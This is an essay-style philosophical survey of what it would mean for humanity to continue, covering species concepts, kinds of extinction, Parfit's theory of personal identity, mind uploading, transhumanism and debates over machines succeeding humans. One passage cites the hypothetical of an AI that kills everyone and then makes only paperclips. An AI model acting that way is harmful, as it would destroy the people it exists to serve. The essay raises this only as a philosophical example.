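# What people want to preserve of humanity: the species as it is, or an identity that may change by controlled steps

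## What could count as humanity continuing

Most work on the survival of humanity, in moral philosophy, bioethics and research on the far future, deals with how likely human extinction is and how bad it would be. Both questions depend on what has to survive for humanity to count as continuing. *Homo sapiens* might last another hundred thousand years much as it is. It might change gradually, through genetic engineering and implants, into something its ancestors would not recognise. Or it might die out while intelligent machines carry on with science, art and industry.

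People who want humanity to continue may have different items on this list in mind. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that the statement "I oppose human extinction" means nothing until the speaker explains the terms. Two people can agree with it even if one hopes to keep the present species and the other hopes to see it replaced.

The question is fairly new. Until the early nineteenth century, most educated Europeans believed that no species could go extinct, because they thought a perfect God had left no gaps in creation. By the 1790s, writers such as William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet expected science to transform human life, but the idea of remaking the human body became prominent later. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) highlights *The World, the Flesh, and the Devil*, a short 1929 book by the scientist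 J. D. Bernal. Bernal predicted that people would one day extend their tools "into the actual structure of living matter", that altered bodies would take many specialised forms, and that humanity might divide into two or more species. He foresaw a quarrel between "humanizers" and "mechanizers" that would end with the two groups separating, one to perfect humanity as it was and the other to move tentatively beyond it. Few people outside scientific circles knew of such ideas until the cyberpunk fiction of the 1980s spread them.

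### The terms

Human enhancement is a technical intervention that raises a healthy person's capacities rather than treating an illness. Vaccination fits neither category well, and a biologist who regards ageing as a disease will call life extension a treatment, though most people in the debate consider it a standard example of enhancement. Blackford adopts the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between moderate enhancement, which improves a capacity to a level within or close to the present human range, and radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that range. Agar's markers for the top of the range are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. A drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would be a debatable case, but an implant that let someone run like a cheetah would clearly be radical enhancement.

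A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or that humans made, and that has at least one capacity far beyond what any person has today. Both a heavily engineered great-grandchild and a computer program can be posthumans.

A lineage is an unbroken line of descent in which each generation comes from the one before. Replacement happens when humanity ends and other beings, not descended from it in the ordinary way, take its place. Successionism is the view that replacement by suitable AI would be acceptable or good. An upload, which is a mind copied from a brain into a computer, does not fit clearly under either lineage or replacement. It would not be born, but it would carry a particular person's memories. Whether that makes it the same person depends on one's view of psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits that links a person's earlier and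 later life.

A continuity preference, finally, is a person's wish that humanity go on, whatever that person takes "humanity" to be.

### What biologists mean by the end of a species

Biology can't settle what counts as humanity continuing by listing the features that make an animal human, because no such list exists for any species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of species, biologists have struggled to find traits that occur in all the members of a species and in nothing else, and evolution works against there being any. Even if every member shared some inherited trait, mutation, recombination or chance could remove it from some of their offspring.

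In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued instead that a species is an individual, as a single organism is, with a place, a beginning and an end. An organism belongs to a species by being part of its history, much as a cell belongs to a body. Gold, by contrast, is a class, because any atom with 79 protons is gold wherever and whenever it exists. Hull argued in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978) that species could not play their part in evolution if they were classes of this kind.

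Treating a species as a historical individual favours ancestry over resemblance. Creatures on a distant planet who happened to match people gene for gene would not be human, because they would have no place in human history. Distant descendants who looked and thought nothing like present people could still belong to the same historical individual, as a moth is the same insect as the caterpillar. Quarfood (1999), in *The individuality of species*, grants that biologists can treat species as individuals but denies that they have to.

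People who see a species as a stretch of history still need a rule for where it ends. Palaeontologists often go by form. When an unbranched line of fossils changes enough over time, they give its earlier and later segments different names, and each named segment is a chronospecies. The living American bison, for instance, is usually traced to a larger Ice Age animal, *Bison antiquus*. If that is right, the older species is gone but has living descendants. Biologists call it pseudoextinction when a species ends by turning into another, with no break in descent.

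Willi Hennig, the German entomologist who founded the modern method of classifying by descent, held that a species ends only when it dies out or splits in two, however much it changes along an unbranched line. His rule and the palaeontologists' rule lead to opposite conclusions about the human future. If everyone's descendants changed together, slowly and enormously, a palaeontologist of the far future would record the pseudoextinction of *Homo sapiens*, while a follower of Hennig would consider it the same species. If Bernal's forecast came true, *Homo sapiens* would end under Hennig's rule once the two branches had separated for good, even if everyone in one branch looked exactly like people today.

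Conservationists face a small version of this problem when they alter an endangered population by selective breeding or synthetic biology to save it. In *The ethics of species extinctions*, Wienhues, Baard and colleagues (2023) distinguish the question of whether the altered population still belongs to the same species from the question of whether that matters morally. A biologist's rule for classifying species can answer only the first question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same distinction for humans. He sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species captures what people have reason to value, and holds that a change large enough to prevent interbreeding with present humans might not be a catastrophe.

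### Terminal and final extinction

Torres has proposed names for at least six types of outcome that the word "extinction" covers. *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres's essay in Truthdig, defines the two that matter most here. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. If *Homo sapiens* disappears forever but leaves successors, the extinction is therefore terminal but not final.

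Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, illustrates the difference between terminal and final extinction with two stories. In one, genetic engineering produces a new species within a generation or two, and the remaining unmodified people later die out. In the other, computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines and humanity dwindles to nothing. In both, humanity dies out but leaves successors, so the extinction is terminal but not final. Torres adds a third type, normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. An AI that killed everyone and then did nothing but make paperclips would be a successor, so the extinction would not be final, but hardly anyone would consider the AI a worthy successor.

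The terms used in the literature have changed. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a notice for an earlier survey of philosophers, Torres used "terminal extinction" for extinction that leaves no successors and "phyletic extinction" for *Homo sapiens* changing into a posthuman species.

Whether humanity has gone extinct depends as much on the definition of "human" as on the definition of "extinction". Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, starts from a minimal definition, under which human extinction has occurred if there were instances of humanity at some time and there are none at some later time. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would imply that human extinction had not occurred if an artificial superintelligence killed every person on Earth and survived. Hilary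 Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who argue for giving great weight to the far future, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, biological or not.

Torres uses these distinctions to accuse many technologists who warn against "human extinction" of caring only about the final kind. One example in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* is Elon Musk, who calls himself a humanist while his company Neuralink works on joining brains to computers. Torres puts Musk in the same camp as the Google co-founder Larry Page, who has called digital life the next step in cosmic evolution. The grouping makes sense for someone who wants to keep *Homo sapiens* as it is. But people with implants have human parents and may have human children, while Page's digital minds would have neither. Other people will care a great deal about that difference,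 which Torres's two terms don't capture.

### Four things a person might value

A finer sorting begins with what people value instead of with kinds of ending. There are at least four candidates:

- **The present kind:** human beings with roughly the bodies, minds and lifespans they have now.
- **The lineage:** an unbroken line of descent from present people, whatever the descendants are like.
- **Traits and culture:** reason, moral sense, humour, music, knowledge of the past or some other favoured set, whoever carries it.
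- **Good lives:** lives that go well for those who live them, human or not.

The four normally occur together, so nobody has to choose between them. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, describes cases in which some continue without the others. In one, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. People go on having children, so the lineage continues, but language, art and science end. In another, a ruined climate or a world tyranny makes every life wretched, though descent and perhaps much of the culture continue. She also discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation lives and dies without knowing that any other ever existed. These people have the same bodies as ours and the line of descent is unbroken, but nothing is handed from one generation to the next. In her machine case, by contrast, uploads or conscious AI continue discovery, culture and enjoyment after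 the last human body has died.

Most people probably value some mixture. Finneron-Burns explicitly does, defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity ends if any one of these is lost, so it ends in the virus case, the wretched world and the machine world. It also ends if a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman who can barely feed themselves, although the species would still have two living members. Someone who let more of one ingredient make up for less of another would judge these cases less severely.

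The pure positions are still useful for comparing futures, and the table applies them to five. "Yes" means that someone who holds the position would think that what they value had continued, whether or not they approved of how it came about.

| Future | Present kind | Lineage | Traits and culture | Good lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change: people stay biologically as they are | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the culture lasts | Yes, if lives go well |
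| Slow endorsed change: descendants become posthuman over many generations, each approving the next step | No | Yes | Yes, if the favoured traits last | Yes, if lives go well |
| Sudden change: everyone becomes posthuman within a few years | No | Yes | Yes, if the favoured traits last | Yes, if lives go well |
| Peaceful replacement: people have fewer and fewer children, and AI carries on | No | No | Yes, if the AI has the favoured traits | Yes, if the AI can have a life that goes well |
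| Extinction with no successor | No | No | No | No |

The rows for slow and sudden change are identical because none of the four values, by itself, gives any weight to speed or to endorsement. Someone who strongly prefers the slow future must therefore have a further reason. They may think a hasty change is more likely to destroy the favoured traits by accident and leaves less time to notice. Or they may count self-government among the traits worth keeping, so that a change nobody had approved would itself damage what they value. Neither kind of reason will persuade someone who values the species as it is, because that person objects to the result however slowly it comes about.

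People who want to preserve humanity are most evenly divided over replacement by machines. Those who value lineage and those who value certain traits can agree about every change to human biology that keeps those traits, and disagree only when the successors are machines. Someone who values lineage might try to extend "descent" to AI because people designed it and trained it on human writing, but this abandons the ordinary meaning of the word and makes the position hard to distinguish from valuing traits.

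The bottom right cell needs a qualification. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some people who care about good lives want more such lives to exist, so they would see an empty world as a vast loss. Others care only that whoever exists lives well. They would find nothing to regret if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result.

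### Whose preference is a "species-level preference"?

When writers speak of what humanity wants for its future, they may mean individuals' wishes about the species, a sum of those wishes, or a wish that the species itself has.

Individuals' wishes are the easiest to make sense of. A person can want something for the species that they do not want for themselves. For example, someone may refuse a brain implant and still hope that people in a thousand years will think better than anyone can now. Such wishes can come from quite personal concerns. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that the date of human extinction does not matter from an impersonal standpoint, and that people reasonably want successors who will remember them and their work. Handfield, in *A good exit*, likewise argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its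 last few generations. Researchers can measure such wishes by asking people or offering them choices, provided the questions distinguish the different meanings of "humanity".

People's combined wishes can also be measured once someone has chosen a rule for combining them, but the choice of rule matters. Suppose that a third of people rank no change first, slow change second and replacement by AI last. Another third rank slow change first, replacement second and no change last. The remaining third would like machines to replace people but, failing that, want people left unaltered, so they rank replacement first, no change second and slow change last. Two thirds then prefer no change to slow change, two thirds prefer slow change to replacement, and two thirds prefer replacement to no change. Majority voting produces no winner because each option loses to another, a possibility that Condorcet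 described in 1785. Other rules, such as averaging scores for how strongly people feel, avoid this problem but assume that one person's seven out of ten means the same as another's. No rule can include the wishes of people in later centuries, because they can't be surveyed.

The language of the field makes it easy to think that the species itself has wishes, separate from those of its members. Finneron-Burns points out that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on risks to humanity's survival, speaks of "our future" and "our potential" as if they belonged to something over and above particular people. She expects to live about forty-three more years and make no great discoveries, yet Ord's "our" includes her. She also notes that the good of humanity, understood this way, can conflict with the good of its members, as when people give up comforts to help the species last longer.

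Something can be good for a thing that has no wishes, as water is good for a forest. *Homo sapiens* has no mind apart from those of its members, and it gives no reports and makes no choices that a researcher could observe. Its long survival is not evidence that it wants to survive, because natural selection would have produced the same record in a species of moss. We can say that a company or a state wants something because it has procedures for reaching decisions, but humanity as a whole has none. Even if it adopted one, such as a world referendum on genetic engineering, the result would be a count of individual votes.

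## Continuity in one person, and whether it carries over to a species

Philosophers have mostly studied survival through change in individual people. Transhumanists, who hope that technology will take people beyond their present biological limits, rely on this work when they argue that someone could live on as a posthuman. If a person can change completely in small steps and still be the same person, perhaps a species can too.

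The word "same" has two meanings here. Two new white billiard balls are exactly similar, but they are two things. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer looks like its earlier self, but it is numerically identical to it, meaning it is the same ball. A woman who says her husband came back from the war a different man means that his character has changed, though she still believes he is the man she married.

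### Parfit's account of survival

The most influential modern theory of personal identity is Derek Parfit's, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It starts from John Locke's idea that a person is the same as some past person if he remembers that person's experiences. Thomas Reid found a flaw in this in 1785. In his example, a general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. This is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

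Parfit repairs the theory with two relations. The first, psychological connectedness, consists of direct mental links between two times, such as a memory of an experience, an act that carries out an earlier intention, or a belief or trait that persists. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number in almost any ordinary life. The second relation, psychological continuity, is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The general has few direct links with the boy but is continuous with him through such a chain.

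A toy example shows the difference between the two relations. If the links that hold from one day to the next in an ordinary life count as 100%, and 80% of those remaining survive each decade, then the share left after *n* decades is 0.8 to the power *n*.

| Years apart | Direct links left | Strongly connected? | Continuous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 51% | Yes | Yes |
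| 40 | 41% | No | Yes |
| 100 | 11% | No | Yes |

Continuity is very easy to keep. Even if only 45% of the links survived each decade, more than 99.9% would survive each day, which is enough to preserve continuity. Only a sudden loss of more than half the links would break it. Someone who lost 59% of them overnight would be as closely connected to his earlier self as the person in the table is after forty years, but he would not be continuous with that earlier self.

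So a person who cares about continuity has a reason to prefer slow change and can accept any result it leads to. A person who cares about connectedness cares how much is left at the end, and slow change only delays the loss. Parfit thought that both relations matter but that connectedness matters more, in theory and in practice. His theory therefore gives less support than people often suppose to the idea that gradual change is harmless. One possible reply is that people may mind losing links less when the loss brings them closer to the person they want to be, but this depends on their approval of the change, which is not part of either relation.

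Parfit adds that continuity amounts to identity only if it has the right kind of cause and does not branch, with one person leading to two. On the strictest version of the first condition, a person's character is continuous through changes that come from ageing, experience or deliberate effort, but not through radical and unwanted changes that someone makes by tampering with the brain. It is unclear how this version applies to a radical but *wanted* change made by the same means, which is what many enhancements would be. Parfit himself did not insist on the strict version, and thought that any cause would do for what matters.

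### The Combined Spectrum

Most people believe the question "Will that person be me?" must have a yes-or-no answer. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that seems to support them. A surgeon is about to cause you great pain, and tells you that during the operation he will replace your memories, and then your character, with Napoleon's. Hardly anyone would stop dreading the pain on hearing this. It seems that you would still be there to feel it, whatever had happened to your mind.

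Parfit turned Williams's case into a series in which the surgeon changes a little more of the mind each time. He added a second series, in which the mind stays the same and surgeons replace more and more of the body's cells with exact duplicates. Someone can maintain that the patient survives to the end of either series alone.

The Combined Spectrum rules this out. In the first case, the surgeons do nothing. In later cases, they replace more and more of the patient's cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at thirty, so body and mind change together. Early on, the patient gains only a few of Garbo's memories and a new enjoyment of acting. In the last case, the surgeons destroy the patient's body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter, and nobody could think that this replica is the patient.

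Two options remain. There may be a sharp line somewhere in the series, so that a few extra cells make the difference between living and dying. No experiment could find this line, because the first patient to deny being the original person could be mistaken. Parfit accepts the other option, that in the middle of the series the question of whether the patient is the original person has no answer. He calls such a question empty. If a club stops meeting and some of its members later start one with the same name and rules, they may ask whether it is the same club. Someone who knows what the rules said and who met when has nothing more to find out.

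The argument works only if there is no soul or other separate entity that would stay with the patient or leave. Parfit allowed that there could have been evidence for one. If people regularly remembered past lives, and archaeologists dug up the bracelets they remembered burying, we might have to believe in something that carries memory from one body to another. He thought we have no such evidence, and a good deal of evidence that memory and character depend on the brain.

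### Division, and a man who lives for 969 years

The non-branching condition leads to Parfit's best-known conclusion, that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of someone's brain into a separate body, and two people wake up with the original person's memories and character. They can't both be the original person, because they are not each other. But each is related to the original person in the way people are ordinarily related to their earlier selves. Parfit argues that if this relation contains everything that matters, and it isn't identity, then identity can't be what matters. It would be strange to count the division as a death when both transplants succeeded.

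The American philosopher David Lewis tried to show that identity and what matters in survival coincide. He held that when a person seems to divide, there were two people all along, who shared their earlier life as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. Parfit replied with a case in which one of the two dies soon after the division. Before the division, both had the same thoughts, including the same wish to survive. Someone continuous with those thoughts lives on for years, but one of the two people is dead. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, notes that Lewis conceded that in such cases a person can rationally want only that someone continuous with them will live, and not that they themselves will.

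Lewis also considered a life too long for its early and late stages to be psychologically connected, that of the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. New memories crowd out old ones, and Lewis supposes for simplicity that no two moments of this life more than 137 years apart are connected. He takes connectedness to be necessary for being the same person, so each stretch of 137 years is a person. One runs from birth to the age of 137, another from the age of one to 138, and so on, with endless overlaps. The old man who dies is therefore a different person from the boy. As *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains, Lewis accepted that a body that outlived its connectedness would later embody a different person, while the standard psychological theory denies this.

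Most people would say that Methuselah simply had a long life. Lewis's answer sounds more reasonable from the point of view of the boy, looking ahead to a ninth century of life in which nobody will remember him or share his aims. Lewis stipulated the figure of 137 years and admitted that any cutoff is more or less arbitrary. But without a cutoff, a being with nothing in common with the boy counts as the same person, provided the change was slow enough.

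### Gradual replacement and copying

The speed of change matters most in the debate about uploading. In gradual replacement, tiny devices replace a person's neurons one by one until the whole brain is artificial. In destructive scan-and-copy, technicians preserve the brain, slice and scan it, and build an artificial brain from the data. Many people would regard the first as survival and the second as death followed by the creation of a copy.

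In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that nobody can consistently hold both opinions. They assume that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then introduce an intermediate procedure, in which the devices sit beside the neurons, learn what the neurons do, and all take over at once when someone throws a switch.

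They argue that instantaneous replacement differs from scan-and-copy only in distance. A device can't occupy the same place as its neuron, so even replacement inside the skull moves each function by some tens of microns. Over billions of neurons, these shifts total hundreds or thousands of kilometres. It therefore seems unlikely that a few more metres, across an operating theatre, would kill the patient.

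Replacing a brain's neurons instantaneously differs from replacing them gradually only in speed. Even a gradual procedure would be fast. To finish in a hundred days, working nonstop, it would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second, and to finish in one day, about a million. If some rate is too fast to survive, then either there is a sharp limit, which looks arbitrary, or survival is a matter of degree, and two identical brains could contain different proportions of the original person. Wiley and Koene find neither option believable, so they conclude that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does, and they think both do.

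This looks like the ancient puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain at a time seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, but in the uploading case people dispute whether the two ends of the series differ.

The answer works against people who have no independent reason to think the ends differ, but those who believe that a person is a physical thing do have one. A wooden ship that its owners repair plank by plank for fifty years never goes out of existence. If they instead burn it and build a duplicate, the ship is gone, even if the duplicate matches the repaired ship atom for atom. The two results have different histories, and puzzling cases between repairing and rebuilding don't remove that difference. Wiley and Koene also object that nobody could detect the supposed difference by examining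 the finished brain. But nobody could detect a perfect forgery by examining only the canvas, either. So their argument shows an inconsistency in people who think psychological continuity is enough for survival but still distrust the scanner, not in people who care about physical continuity.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a person would survive the gradual route. If surgeons replaced 1% of your brain with a circuit that did the same job, you would surely survive, since otherwise the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without their knowledge. Each later step is like the first, so you would survive them all. Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, too, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. The circuits differ from Lego because they work as neurons do, but that helps only if preserving the brain's functions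 is enough to preserve the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Chalmers adds that friends and family would accept the result as the same person, but they would also accept a perfect double.

The philosopher Eric Olson rejects the psychological starting point. In *The Human Animal* (1997) and later work, he argues that each of us is an organism. There is a human animal in your chair, and it has a working brain, so it is presumably thinking. Unless there are two thinkers in the chair, you are that animal. You therefore last as long as its biological life does, with or without any memories. The main difficulty for this view is transplant cases. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, to another body, and someone woke up there with all your memories, most people would say that you had moved, but Olson must say that you are the animal left behind without a cerebrum.

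On Olson's view, a person can survive some changes that would end their existence on the psychological theory, and vice versa. A drug that gave someone an entirely new mind would not end that person's existence if the organism survived. An upload would never be the original person, however gradually the neurons were replaced, because no animal would remain once the last living tissue was gone. People who value humanity's lineage make a similar distinction.

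### Whether anyone could become posthuman

If a person can survive only so much change, some enhancements may destroy the people they are supposed to benefit. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, traces this objection to Aristotle, who asked whether we should wish for a friend to become a god. Aristotle thought not, because the god would no longer be our friend, so wishing our friend the greatest good would mean wishing them out of existence.

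Walker takes the objection seriously because it would undermine consent. He compares two experiments that might each produce a being far more intelligent than any human. In one, doctors graft fetal neurons into the brain of an adult volunteer. In the other, they engineer an embryo to grow a larger brain. The first looks much easier to defend because the volunteer can agree to the risk. But if he would not survive the change, he can agree only to his own death and the reuse of his body. The resulting person, like the engineered child, would have consented to nothing. Nor could anyone defend the operation as an exercise of the volunteer's right over his own body, since that right ends with his death.

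Walker's main answer is that a person may survive a radical change if it is gradual. An infant changes enormously in becoming an adult, but nobody thinks that growing up kills the child. Someone who became a little wiser each day for decades might become posthuman in the same way. If this is right, the objection only makes the process slower, because people who couldn't claim a right to become posthuman overnight could still claim a right to each of many small operations. His answer leaves open whose approval should count when the being that approves the last operation is so unlike the person who approved the first.

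Walker then wonders whether the change even has to be slow. He imagines an island people, *Homo lamarkian*, whose babies look like ours until they are two days old, then turn overnight into adults who speak the language and know the culture. The islanders would consider the baby and the adult the same individual, much as we do a caterpillar and a butterfly. Walker answers the objection that a caterpillar's change is natural and an enhancement is not by arguing that human beings already shape themselves through their own decisions, such as choosing their education and friends.

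These cases show that large changes don't always end a life, but not that a person could survive becoming posthuman. On Olson's view, a child survives growing up because growing up is a stage in the life of a human organism. On Parfit's view, an infant has almost no direct links with the adult it becomes, so an adult with equally few links to a posthuman successor would have little to look forward to. Walker calls his suggestions a hint of how an answer might go.

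Weir raises a different problem with the usual reasons for wanting to be posthuman. Transhumanists tell people that they could escape death and enjoy a far better life. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for instance, is signed by the reader's possible future self. This appeal assumes that it matters a great deal whether the future person is you. But to explain how someone could survive an upload, transhumanists say that a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which the machine would preserve. This is similar to Parfit's theory of personal identity, and Parfit argued that if such a theory is true, identity isn't what matters. Weir therefore argues that the reason for wanting to become posthuman conflicts with the reason for thinking it possible, because they rely on opposite views of personal identity.

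A transhumanist could keep the pattern theory and still insist that survival is important. The philosopher Ernest Sosa defends this position with an analogy. A man who loves cubes, and then learns that a cube is a solid with six square faces, should start to care about such solids. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst, believing it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. That person can reasonably stop valuing it. Which analogy fits depends on whether people's concern for their own future rests on a false belief that they are something deeper than a pattern. Sosa's argument requires that people still have this concern after the belief is corrected, and Weir thinks that many would not.

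A transhumanist can also return to the ordinary view that identity is a deep further fact, one that doesn't follow from any facts about brains and minds. Then survival matters as much as anyone could wish, but no test would show whether the person who woke up in the machine was you. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will work this out. Weir doubts that it could, because more computing power would only yield more facts about brains and minds.

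Parfit (1982) considers the charge that, on a view like his, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die, and calls it "too strong". Weir at one point sums up Parfit's conclusion less moderately, as the claim that people should place no value on their future existence, but grants that they can still value the continuities themselves. Weir expects this value to be modest and to shrink as the links weaken. If so, people who care about the links have reason to choose enhancements that change as little as possible.

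The dilemma applies only to people who want to become posthuman for their own sake. It is not an argument against someone who wants posthumans to exist but doesn't expect to become one. Weir says he would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles. In the terms used earlier, those are a lineage and a culture, and neither requires that he survive.

### From a person to a species

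Parfit explained his view of persons by comparing them with nations. He wrote that the survival of a nation just consists in continuities of population, territory, culture and politics, and that when these hold only in part, there may be no answer to whether the nation still exists. Weir gives the example of England before and after the Norman Conquest of 1066. Few people are disturbed by the lack of an answer or suspect that some hidden fact about England would settle the matter.

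The idea of overlapping chains carries over quite easily to humanity, because a species resembles a nation in this respect. Each generation shares most of its genes, habits and beliefs with the one before, even when the first and last generations in a long series share very little. "Are they still human?" may be an empty question at some point in the middle of a long transformation, because someone who knew all about these descendants' ancestry, bodies, minds and customs would have nothing left to find out.

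The difference between continuity and connectedness also applies to a species. Suppose, as a simplification, that each generation keeps 99% of whatever someone values in the one before. After 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, slightly less than half is left, though nobody along the way would have noticed a break. Whether humanity has continued in the sense that person cares about depends on whether they wanted an unbroken chain or distant descendants who have something in common with them. If we applied Lewis's rule for Methuselah, there would be many overlapping humanities, each lasting as long as its generations remain connected to one another. People today would belong to some that reach back into prehistory and others that reach into the future, but to none that includes both themselves and a descendant with whom they share nothing.

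For a person, branching is a bizarre possibility that philosophers invented to test a theory, but populations split all the time and also merge. Parfit's condition that identity may not branch has the same effect as Hennig's rule that a species ends when it divides. But Parfit's argument about double success also applies to species. If one line of posthuman descendants would be a satisfactory continuation of humanity, a second line can't turn the result into an extinction. The possibility of war between the two branches might give people reason to fear a split, but the loss of a single "humanity" would not.

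The analogy also fails because humanity has no point of view of its own. A person can imagine tomorrow from the inside, dreading its pains and looking forward to its pleasures, and this makes Williams's case of the surgeon compelling. Humanity cannot anticipate its future in this way, or later find out from the inside whether it survived. It is therefore fairly easy to believe that the question of humanity's survival may have no answer, though this is very hard to believe about one's own survival.

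Generations don't share memories either. A daughter may know a lot about her mother's childhood, but she doesn't remember it. She can still finish her mother's book, and townspeople can finish a cathedral their great-grandparents began. In both cases an intention leads to a later act, as in Parfit's account, except that the intention and the act belong to different people. Such links depend on teaching, records and young people's willingness to continue the work, so a society can lose them without any change in its biology.

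The parts of a species are people, who can be wronged, unlike the planks replaced in a ship. When a population changes because its members die and others take their place, it matters whether they died of old age or someone killed them, and whether anyone forced them to stop having children. A theory of how a whole survives the replacement of its parts does not address this. One population could change through a crime and another without one, at the same speed and with the same final result.

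Wiley and Koene's argument about uploading also has a counterpart for species. One posthuman population might descend from present people over a thousand generations, while a factory assembles a second, with identical genes and thoughts, after the last human has died. Someone who values only certain traits has no reason to prefer the first population, but someone who values lineage does. That preference involves no fallacy, because lineage depends on history and only the first population descends from present people.

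### Mortality and the next generation

Nearly everyone now alive will be dead in 120 years, but if people go on having children, hardly anyone will describe this as the end of humanity. Wanting the species to continue is therefore different from wanting to survive personally, although the same person may want both. In lectures summarised by the Templeton Foundation, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile. The species would die out without anyone living dying any earlier, and he thinks most people would be appalled.

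In a 2024 essay, the blogger nostalgebraist used generational turnover to argue against people who fear that AI will displace humanity. In nostalgebraist's view, the fear comes from a transhumanist refusal to accept death. Earlier generations knew that they would die and that humanity would keep changing in ways they could neither imagine nor control. They left the world to their children, "biological or otherwise", and to their students. People who hope to live forever would never have to give it up, and nostalgebraist accuses them of wanting to "strangle posterity" and "freeze time in place".

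McKenzie (2024) replied in *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* that much of this is factually wrong. Many people in the past believed in an afterlife, so they did not expect death to be the end. This is true but somewhat beside the point, because people who expect an afterlife still have to leave their farms to their children. McKenzie is more convincing against the claim that progress depends on people dying. People change their minds within their own lifetimes, as many have about gay marriage, and treatments for ageing might restore some of the mental flexibility that people lose as they get older. One reader commented that companies also grow slow and conservative with age, even though they have no bodies. If so, medicine might not solve the problem completely.

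McKenzie also doubts that future people will be as strange to us as nostalgebraist expects. Old books often seem familiar, and people today have essentially the same DNA as their authors and developed in the same kind of womb. But people still read these books partly because they have stayed readable. And genetic engineering might change the DNA this argument relies on, so the argument can't be extended to a posthuman future.

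The disagreement matters most where nostalgebraist treats AI as one more generation of heirs. McKenzie answers, "No, our children are not AIs", and adds that earlier generations would almost certainly have fought to stop machines from replacing all their descendants. McKenzie states this as obvious and offers no evidence. Still, the fact that each generation replaces the last doesn't show that AI could be the next one, just as a brain that survives losing and repairing some of its cells might not survive being gradually converted to Lego. To accept AI as an heir, a person needs some reason to think that what they value in humanity would pass to it, and accepting their own death doesn't give them one.

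## Reasons to value humanity as it is

Many people would feel that something had been lost if humanity turned into something else, even something better, but they may find it hard to say why. Evolution produced human nature without aiming at anything. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) point out in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* that this creates a problem for bioconservatives, who oppose enhancement because they want to conserve humanity as it is. If they think human nature has value in itself, they must explain why features that evolution happened to produce are worth keeping. Some philosophers avoid the problem by arguing that human nature matters because it is ours, or because it already exists.

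### Loyalty to the species

The English philosopher Bernard Williams wrote his essay "The Human Prejudice" in reply to a charge that Peter Singer made famous. Singer thinks that giving a creature extra weight because of its species is a prejudice like racism or sexism, and calls it speciesism. Williams's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing is important from the point of view of the universe. Things are important only to someone.
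2. To human beings, it matters a great deal whether a creature is human.
3. The features that Singer prefers to go by, such as sentience and rationality, also matter only because human beings care about them.
4. Therefore, people may favour human beings simply because they are human.

In Williams's example, people who hear that there are human beings in a burning building rush to help without asking anything else about them. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains why Williams thought this preference for humans differed from racism. Racists either discriminate without giving reasons or offer bad ones, such as invented differences in intelligence. People who favour humans openly give "it's a human being" as their reason and usually have nothing more basic to add. Williams accepted that this difference does not prove that favouring humans is innocent.

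Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who decide that the world would improve if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or removed us altogether. Someone who judges creatures only by their capacities seems to have no grounds to resist. Williams thought people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a small nation may resist a larger one that wants to absorb it. The same reasoning would apply to a plan to replace humanity with superior machines.

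Singer accepts the conclusion that Williams hoped would embarrass him. He says that if a fair and well-informed judge found that only humanity's removal could prevent much greater injustice and misery, people should side with the judge, though he thinks it far-fetched that this would ever happen. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu instead objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He thinks that people really value personhood, which consists of capacities such as reason and self-awareness. If the humans in the burning building were permanently unconscious, he expects that people would be far less eager to save them. He also thinks that hardly anyone would mind if half of the people we know turned out to be made of silicon instead of carbon, and concludes that biological species can't be what matters.

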